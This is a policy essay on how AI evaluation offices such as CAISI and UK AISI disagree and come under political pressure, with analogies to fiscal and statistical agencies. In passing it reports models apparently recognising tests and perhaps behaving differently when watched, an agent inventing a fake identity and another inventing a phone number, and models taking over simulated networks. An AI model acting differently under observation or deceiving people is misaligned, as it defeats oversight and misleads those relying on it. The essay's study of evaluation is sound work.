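| Singapore | 4 | Basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | Basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The British and American teams' results were 9.4 points apart, although their margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Neither team had made a mistake this time. The gap arose because the American team had spent longer improving its prompt, so its score is probably the better guide to what the model can do. The margins cover only chance, and a minister who took them for the whole uncertainty would badly underestimate it.

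### The third joint exercise

The network published the main lessons of a larger exercise in July 2025, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The full report followed in January 2026. The United States did not take part, though the testers ran one of the benchmarks with software that CAISI had built.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, Australian and EU testers gave 119 hacking puzzles to two open models, labelled Model E and Model F. Forty puzzles came from Cybench, a hard public benchmark, and 79 from Intercode, an easier one. The testers agreed on a common setup of ten attempts per puzzle, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text). Each institute then changed some settings, one at a time.

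Most of the changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the models' tools had a significant effect. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit hardly helped, apparently because it used the extra tokens to continue with approaches that weren't working. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting.

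This seems to conflict with the pilot, where small choices moved scores a lot. But in the third exercise the institutes had agreed on the basics beforehand and measured the effect of a few deliberate changes, whereas offices working alone would differ in many ways at once. The models were also fairly weak, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that a low token limit could hold back more capable ones.

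Chance was a bigger problem. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model solves a puzzle with probability $p$, two offices that each test it once will get different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is one half. Offices can also report the same performance in different ways. A model that solves a puzzle on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so one office could correctly report 10% and another 65%.

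Outsiders would struggle to check some of the findings. Seah and colleagues report that Model E, but not Model F, got worse when the testers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. Somebody probably swapped the labels, but neither document names the models, so nobody outside the exercise can rerun the test to find out.

Other participants tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, in nine languages. Both people and two AI judges marked the results. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, when agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the people failed them, but some of the AI judges passed them because the agents had not finished the task. The people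 also disagreed with each other about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Two offices could therefore read the same transcripts and publish different scores.

### Official scores and reruns

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in published results. They built a shared database of AI test scores and reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's public collection of tests. They compared the new scores with the official ones question by question.

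The scores on one benchmark couldn't be compared because a change in the data-processing software meant that the two runs used different questions. On another, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and did slightly better. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and the rest probably differed because the models choose words partly at random.

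Independent assessments of the same AI model can differ widely. Researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The difference came from the testing software.

Batzner and colleagues could diagnose these cases because they had the individual answers. Most published scores include much less detail. For 98% of the database's results, the publisher does not say which service or software ran the model. A second office that received only the first office's final scores would often see a disagreement it could not explain.

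### How far behind DeepSeek V4 was

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download. Estimates of how far it or similar models trailed the leading models range from two to eight months.

| Source | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report | V4 and the leading models, on standard reasoning tests | 3–6 |
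| CAISI, using DeepSeek's data | V4 and leading American models | about 2 |
| CAISI, using its own tests | V4 and leading American models | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI's figures describe groups of models. Its index had no score for V4 itself when it calculated the four-month gap.

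The choice of tests explains most of the difference between CAISI and DeepSeek. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
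| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and well behind it on the last three, which DeepSeek had left out of its report. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad.

PortBench and CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so part of the difference may come from contamination of the public tests. But V4 also did badly on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform and does not count among its uncontaminated tests. DeepSeek may have put less work into hacking and unfamiliar kinds of task.

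CAISI's weighting also affects the lag it finds. It weights five subjects equally, then divides each subject's weight equally among its tests. Of the nine tests V4 took, three cover mathematics, while hacking and abstract reasoning have one each. The last three tests in the table therefore carry half the total weight. Another office could reasonably give mathematics more weight and find a shorter lag.

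Converting scores to months adds more room for disagreement, and Epoch AI's index can support a gap between open and closed models of four months, six months or more than eight. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it might plausibly be as good, meaning that it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled data. The average gap is four months by that definition and six if the open model must have the higher score outright. Epoch AI also found that open models were 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

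The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains why this happens. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a lagging model's score rarely exactly matches an earlier leader's. An analyst can measure the lag from the next better model, from the next worse one, or from a smooth line fitted through the scores. scaling01 prefers the line, and CAISI also fits trend lines.

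DeepSeek was more modest about its results than CAISI's comparison suggests. CAISI took DeepSeek's data to mean that V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and conceded a gap of three to six months. The company's estimate was therefore two to five months from CAISI's, rather than the six months implied by CAISI's comparison. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes DeepSeek's figure as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

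A percentage can make the same gap look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. But V4 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on science questions and 39 points behind on hacking, so readers learn little from a single percentage unless they know which test it came from.

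Test settings probably explain little of the difference in results, because CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on the science questions. A second office with its own private tests could still add a lot by showing whether V4's poor result was specific to PortBench.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could use it to secure their software. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" from earlier ones. It found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

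Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model had brought a practical gain in finding new flaws.

The two assessments are compatible because they mostly address different questions. UK AISI measured what the model did in its tests, while Epoch AI also asked what had changed in real software. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported many flaws, but they had also begun spending much more on looking for them. If a company spends four times as much and finds four times as many flaws, the new model may be no better at finding them than the old one. A fair test would give both models the same budget and the same software. Epoch AI worked from public evidence, but an official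 tester with access to the model could run that test.

Others drew different conclusions from the evidence. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, saw significant advances in finding flaws as well as exploiting them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50". Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe.

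Part of this argument is about what counts as a leap. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, did not consider the model a break in the trend after accounting for its size and the time since earlier models, but he still thought its hacking ability had become "quite scary". A model can be much better than its predecessor and still roughly fit the trend. An official deciding how quickly to repair hospital networks needs to know how capable the model is, even if that capability was expected.

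Tom Quinn reported that UK AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Its simulated networks had no security staff fighting back, and a model lost no points for setting off alarms, according to passages quoted in the discussion thread by dgavey, in *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Another office that ran the same simulation would probably get a similar score, but it would need to add defenders to answer the question.

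### Forecasts that differ by decades

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later dates. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

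Some of the gap exists because the milestones differ. AI could master AI research, a single occupation, long before it masters every other kind of office work. The AI Futures Project's forecast about top experts is closer to the panel's question. It sets a higher standard of skill but allows exceptions, whereas one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone for years.

Exceptions alone seem unlikely to explain a twenty-year difference. The forecasters probably also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already accelerating one company's research. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its study of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project had also been more cautious earlier, when even the contributor who expected such an AI researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance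 of one before 2029.

New evidence may not bring the two groups together, even if both interpret it correctly. Suppose a result is three times as likely if AI will transform office work by 2030 as if it won't. Someone who began at 50% should move to 75%, and someone who began at 5% should move to about 14%, so the gap between them would grow from 45 to about 61 percentage points. A government would learn more by asking both groups to forecast the same events over the next year, such as whether AI will complete a particular research project without help, and then scoring their answers.

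### A result on which the developer and the tester agreed

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The testers had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

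UK AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. A company that gives its product such a rating invites restrictions on it, so this is more convincing than a tester's agreement that a product is safe. (It is also a kind of advertisement for a powerful model.)

The agreement was easier to reach because the result was so clear. A slightly better prompt can lift a model that usually scores about 45% over a 50% threshold, but it is unlikely to matter when one model succeeds every time and its predecessor never does.

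The assessments were not fully independent, because UK AISI tested OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's help. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended, and the network again had no active defenders. The result is strong evidence that the models can break into a hardened network that nobody is monitoring, but weaker evidence about a company whose security staff would notice the attack and respond.

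### What a second tester can expose

The disagreements have four main causes, and a second tester is much better at dealing with some than others.

| Cause | Example | What a second tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test settings | Singapore's 89.9% became 96.2% | Find the error and usually correct it |
| Choice of measure | Open models are four or six months behind | Show how much the answer depends on the measure |
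| Inference to the real world | Mythos Preview's value for finding new flaws | Help if it runs a different kind of test or has data on real attacks |
| Prior beliefs | Dates from 2027 to 2050 | Very little |

The offices may miss even an error in the settings unless they exchange their code and the model's answers. They should do so only after each has finished a first round alone. In the 2024 pilot, the teams met every week during testing, which may have removed some differences before anyone could record them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested that testers register their methods in advance, which would also stop an office from quietly changing its measure after seeing the results.

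### Blind spots that offices share

Agreement between offices is weak evidence when they use the same public benchmarks, since contamination could inflate all their scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. An agent that could do the rest of a task may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

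They propose giving agents a few long, realistic tasks and studying closely what happens. In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on developing the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it.

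A second office could learn things from a realistic task that it would never learn by repeating the first office's benchmark. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one or two runs cannot rank models and that other groups may be unable to reproduce them. The offices would also find it harder to explain why a benchmark and a realistic task gave different results. Three of the paper's contributors work at UK AISI, and two of them also worked on the third joint exercise, so the same few people may carry even new methods between offices.

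These assessors also share limits on their access to models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it notes that companies do not always release their best models. CAISI and UK AISI see some unreleased models, but by agreement with the same developers. If a developer gave both of them an early version of a model and then improved it, both would underrate the released version.

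Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the fraud and privacy tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least two English-language cases in which Model A seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and five for Model B. One agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly". It might have refused if it had thought the application was real, in which case the test overstated the danger. A test would understate the danger if a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

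In either case, several offices using similar simulations would probably get the same misleading result. More realistic tools and covert tests like GAO's would help.

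## Whether rivalry protects estimates from political pressure

A second tester can expose the first tester's mistakes only if officials let somebody see the results. In June 2026 American officials told CAISI to stop publishing most of its results. Other bodies were testing many of the same models, so they could partly fill the gap.

### CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The two published accounts differ. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job,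 partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. It didn't cite a conflict of interest, though someone who had just left Anthropic might have had one in judging the company's models.

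On June 9, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s account. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. Concern was growing at the time that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally and sharing its work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

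National security is a good reason to withhold some of what CAISI learns, such as a working jailbreak or the attack a model wrote, but a weaker reason to withhold a score. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 disclosed that a model anyone can download had never refused to help build an attack. That is more useful to a criminal than the score of an American model the criminal can't get. Withholding a score is easiest to justify before release, when officials might argue that a high score would help foreign spies choose which American model to steal. That argument is much weaker once the developer has advertised the model's abilities.

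Publishing only some reports can mislead people more than publishing none. Suppose an office tests 100 models and finds 30 of them dangerous, but officials block half of the reports on dangerous models. Readers would see 85 reports, 15 of them on dangerous models, and would put the share of dangerous models at 18% instead of 30%. In July CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models. One, a joint assessment with UK AISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. It gives an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but doesn't name them in the text.

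Officials have no need to change an estimate they can ignore, and CAISI's results also had little effect on the year's biggest decision about a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the department took 18 days to lift the last of the restrictions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But it also reports that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

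Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department would name a new director within weeks. It had not named one by November 8, according to ABC News.

### Congress and the withheld framework

Some of the criticism came from the president's own party. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's new role, praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in Chinese models, and argued that published tests help companies and outside researchers build better ones.

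Democrats asked more pointed questions. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators asked which officials judged the risk from a model, what CAISI's role was, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the halt. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan called for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI had reportedly dropped that subject from its latest evaluations. However, the plan called for publication only "as appropriate", so officials could decide not to publish.

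Members of the minority party can write letters, but they can't normally issue subpoenas. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She did not mention CAISI in the passages quoted in House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), but her experience suggests that the other letters could achieve little. Such letters may matter more after January 2027, when Lofgren's party takes control of the House.

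The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the US government's framework for reviewing models before release, and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's case that the executive was influencing which companies could release products, and to whom, under rules that outsiders couldn't read. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

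On October 30 the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, covering classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged communications within government. The exemption for privileged communications mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, so it doesn't clearly apply to a framework that the administration says it has finished. The classification claim is harder for outsiders to dispute. Releasing test questions and thresholds could help a developer prepare a model to pass, or help an enemy learn what worries the NSA, but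 neither danger explains why the public can't see a list of who is responsible for what.

By then the administration was also moving CAISSI's leaders closer to the president. In October Reuters reported that, according to a White House official, coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. Three senior CAISSI officials were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In about April, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre.

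Coordination was a problem. Several agencies were involved in the Anthropic decision, and an office is of little use if nobody consults it. Supporters of the move told ABC News that it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI result, but those who would have to object to such a change now report to the officials most likely to request it.

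### What other testers could replace

After June, other estimators could still publish a good deal of what CAISI no longer did.

| CAISI's work | Who else could publish it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests of downloadable Chinese models | UK AISI, Epoch AI, anyone with enough computing power | Little |
| Tests for Chinese censorship | University and private researchers | A regular official series |
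| Safeguards on public chatbots | GAO and private testers | Repeated tests that allow comparisons |
| Unreleased American models with safeguards off | UK AISI, if developers agree | Findings that developers or governments keep secret |
| Classified tests | No outside body | All of it |

The British institute, UK AISI, was the best substitute, and no American official could order it to stop publishing. In July it published results from its own hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in December its results for OpenAI's newest models. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their summer models listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had discovered.

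But the British institute has access to American models only because the developers allow it. An administration that wanted to restrict that access could pressure the developers, or use export controls, as it did in June. British officials also have their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

The classified tests were the biggest loss, and no rival could replace them. NIST (2026) noted in May that developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements allowed testing in classified settings, where staff from across government could take part. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, which set up the new classified hacking tests, might have checked one another, but CISA was poorly placed to challenge anyone. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all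 its senior career officials.

Congress also couldn't learn from outside tests what the government had known when it acted. If UK AISI had published a full assessment of Fable 5 on June 13, readers could have judged whether the model was dangerous, but they still wouldn't have known whether CAISI had told the Commerce Department the same thing the day before. Congress would need to know that to decide whether officials had followed the evidence.

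### A British budget without a forecast

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had no official rival when ministers bypassed it in 2022. Liz Truss became prime minister that September, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed the Treasury's top civil servant within days. The OBR had given Kwarteng a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it, but he declined. On September 23 he announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, financed by borrowing, without an official estimate of their effect on the public finances. The law allowed this because the announcement, known as the "mini-budget", was not formally a budget.

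The pound fell to a record low against the dollar the following Monday. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4% to about 5% in three trading days, and on September 28 the Bank of England promised to buy bonds to keep the market functioning. Truss dismissed Kwarteng in mid-October, his successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss resigned soon afterwards.

Investors were reacting to the borrowing itself, at a time of high inflation and rising interest rates, as well as to the government's decision to ignore its forecaster. Pension funds made the fall in bond prices much worse, because their investment strategies forced them to sell bonds as prices dropped. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half the fall to these forced sales. An OBR forecast published on the same day might have frightened investors too, since it would have shown how much the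 plan would add to the debt. Still, many people saw the missing forecast as a sign that ministers had something to hide, and the government soon brought forward the date of the next one.

Outside experts filled part of the gap. The Institute for Fiscal Studies had warned before the announcement that large permanent tax cuts would put the debt on an unsustainable path. It could do so because most of the data were public. But its estimates had no official standing, and Kwarteng was free to ignore them.

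Parliament responded by strengthening the existing office. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for a report before the government announces tax or spending measures above 1% of GDP. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee and produce the report anyway, as soon as practicable. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt.

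An AI law could work the same way. If officials restricted a model, or allowed its release after a review, without a published assessment, the testing office would have to write one and send it to Congress. Investors are much less likely to enforce such a rule than they were in 2022, because a government that withholds an AI assessment does not immediately have to borrow from people who wanted to read it.

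### Three dismissals in 2025

American officials removed three heads of estimating bodies in 2025 after unwelcome findings, and the existence of other estimators protected none of them.

On August 1 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Commissioners don't calculate the estimates, and see them only when the staff have nearly finished. The large revisions were a fair reason to ask questions about the survey, which fewer employers had been answering, but William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

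In early July the payroll company ADP estimated that private employers had cut 33,000 jobs in June. The bureau first reported that the whole economy had gained 147,000 jobs that month, and in August it revised that figure down to 14,000. ADP's estimate was a reason to believe the revision, but it didn't save McEntarfer's job. ADP also adjusts its own figures to match a more complete count that the bureau publishes, so its estimates would be a much poorer check if officials corrupted the bureau's data.

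The publication schedule offered better protection. The bureau sets its release dates long in advance, and its career staff kept to them after the president removed the commissioner. The numbers they published in September were even worse. They reported a gain of just 22,000 jobs for August and changed the June figure to a loss, and days later they estimated that the number of jobs in March 2025 had been overstated by about 900,000.

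The second case concerned the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies. In April 2025 the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, in the United States. The administration had claimed the opposite to justify deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had asked analysts to rewrite the document so that it could not be used against her or the president. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, and moved the council from the CIA's headquarters to her own. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

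The council's procedure had worked as it should. Most agencies agreed, and the FBI recorded a partial dissent that was closer to the administration's view. The competing opinions gave readers a fuller picture but did not protect the council's leaders. The public learned the judgement's contents because a press-freedom group obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had several rivals. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a leaked early assessment by the agency suggested the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes "obliterated" the sites. The CIA's director soon announced that new intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. Both judgements could have been honest, because the first was early and the agency had low confidence in it. In August the defence secretary,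 Pete Hegseth, fired the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence and gave no detailed explanation, so the link to the Iran assessment is likely but unproven.

In this case, the second estimate mostly helped the administration, which could quote the CIA against the Defense Intelligence Agency. The public could not compare the evidence. A president who oversees two secret offices can choose which findings to release, and could do the same with the NSA and CAISI.

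### CBO's critics

CBO has had an easier time, although its critics in Congress want many changes. Brady makes the most detailed version of their case in *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*, written for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending. Brady told the House Budget Committee that CBO should publish confidence intervals with its cost estimates, because a single dollar figure can hide a wide range of possible outcomes. Brady also wants CBO to compare its estimates for major laws with their actual costs after they pass, and supports a bill that would make CBO release enough of its data and models for outsiders to reproduce its work.

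These are mostly good ideas, and several would suit an AI office. Brady also wants outside audits of CBO's software and methods that don't second-guess particular estimates, and enough money for CBO to keep up with Congress's requests. Another proposal would make the White House budget office give CBO its technical data by February 1 each year. CBO now has to wait until the president's budget becomes public, so the reform would make it less dependent on its main official rival.

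Brady would also give CBO a panel of 15 health advisers. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's budget committee would each appoint three, and CBO's director would appoint the other three, so neither party could fill the panel with its own people.

Other critics have cared more about getting a different answer than about improving the method. In 2025 the White House accused CBO of partisanship over its estimates of the president's tax and spending bill. CBO found that the Senate's version would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republican senators then adopted a baseline that treated expiring tax cuts as permanent, under which the same bill reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. There is a case for such a baseline, since Congress often extends expiring tax cuts, but the choice of baseline alone changed the bill's apparent cost by almost $4 trillion.

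CBO published estimates on both baselines, and its director kept his job. Outside groups, including the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, also calculated that the bill would add trillions to deficits. That made the charge of partisanship harder to believe. Of these examples, this is probably the strongest evidence for rivalry, which worked here because the rivals could read the bill and did not need CBO's permission or data.

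### A rival as the instrument of pressure

A government can also create a rival to discredit an estimate it dislikes. In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to review the science of climate change: the physicist Steven Koonin, the climatologists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. All were well known for arguing that mainstream assessments exaggerate the danger. In April the administration dismissed the several hundred volunteers writing the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on the subject, so the new panel was closer to a replacement than a competitor.

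The five worked in private for about two months. Their report accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but argued that the warming might do less economic harm than people commonly believe and that aggressive policies to prevent it could do more harm than good. The Energy Department released it on July 29, 2025, and the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in a proposal to withdraw the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars.

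Wright defended the panel as a way to restore open debate. Koonin had argued for years that climate science needed a "red team" to attack the official conclusions. That idea is respectable and close to the case for competitive analysis, but a red team is useful when the people it criticises can answer before anyone acts on its conclusions. The panel had no members who held the mainstream view, and the EPA cited its report the day it came out. Team B's panel on Soviet objectives had the same one-sided membership in 1976.

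More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded quickly with a review of over 400 pages, published in early September. They found that the panel had misrepresented studies and cherry-picked evidence, and concluded that its report was unfit to guide policy. Two weeks later the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. Independent estimators were especially useful here because they had access to the published literature and many of them had contributed to it.

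The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists also sued. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise the government to have a fair balance of viewpoints, hold open meetings and make their records public. The government argued that the law did not cover the panel, which Wright dissolved in September. In January 2026 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law in creating and running the panel. When the EPA withdrew its finding the next month, it relied on legal arguments rather than the panel's report.

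The scientists and the lawsuit seem to have made the report too weak to use, though the EPA still got the policy it wanted. A similar episode involving AI would be harder to expose. Outsiders could check the panel's claims about warming against decades of published data, but they could not check a hand-picked panel's claim that classified tests had shown an unreleased model to be safe. They also would not know if the panel had ignored a warning from CAISI's staff.

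Such a panel could be biased in either direction, since an administration that wanted to punish a developer could also use it to block that developer's next model.

### Protections that work without a rival

A fixed term is weak protection if the person who dislikes an estimate can still dismiss its author. The president dismissed McEntarfer about a year and a half into her four-year term. The chancellor, by contrast, can dismiss the OBR's leaders only with the consent of a parliamentary committee. Congress may be unable to give itself the same veto over an official in the executive branch, because American courts have generally protected the president's power to remove such officials. It can give stronger protection to the head of one of its own offices. For example, the head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot dismiss that person.

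In these cases, the duty to publish protected estimates more than rivalry did, and it doesn't require a second office. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept reporting bad news after losing its commissioner because it had a timetable, and everyone would have noticed a missing jobs report. CAISI had no timetable, so outsiders learned of the halt from a newspaper. Congress could require CAISI to publish its main scores within, say, 30 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a classified annex for the intelligence committees. If an official ordered a delay, CAISI would have to publish the official's name and reason. Officials could still pressure staff to soften a report, but they could no longer suppress it secretly.

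The bill to put CAISI into law would do less than its supporters hope unless it includes such a duty. Transformer argues that a legal basis would help protect the centre from political influence. It would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials silenced CAISI in June without abolishing it.

Open membership matters most for panels that rely on judgement. The advisory committee law let the climate panel's critics get its records and a ruling against the panel, but only after the report had come out. The law also exempts committees that work for the CIA, so it would not have stopped Team B. A law on AI panels could require balanced membership even when meetings must be secret, and could let the congressional intelligence committees see the list of members before the work starts.

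Answering to a different authority is the one protection that usually requires another office. GAO could publish its chatbot tests in November because it works for Congress, and CBO could publish an estimate that both the White House and the Senate majority disliked. A second office inside the executive branch would add much less protection, because the instruction that silenced CAISI could just as easily have gone to two offices.

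A rival estimate can also reduce what officials gain by suppressing their own. If UK AISI is likely to publish a model's hacking score next month, US officials gain little by hiding CAISI's score and might be embarrassed if they do. That risk is very small for the NSA's classified tests, so the law should require the officials who run them to send the full results to Congress.

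## How disagreements between estimators are settled

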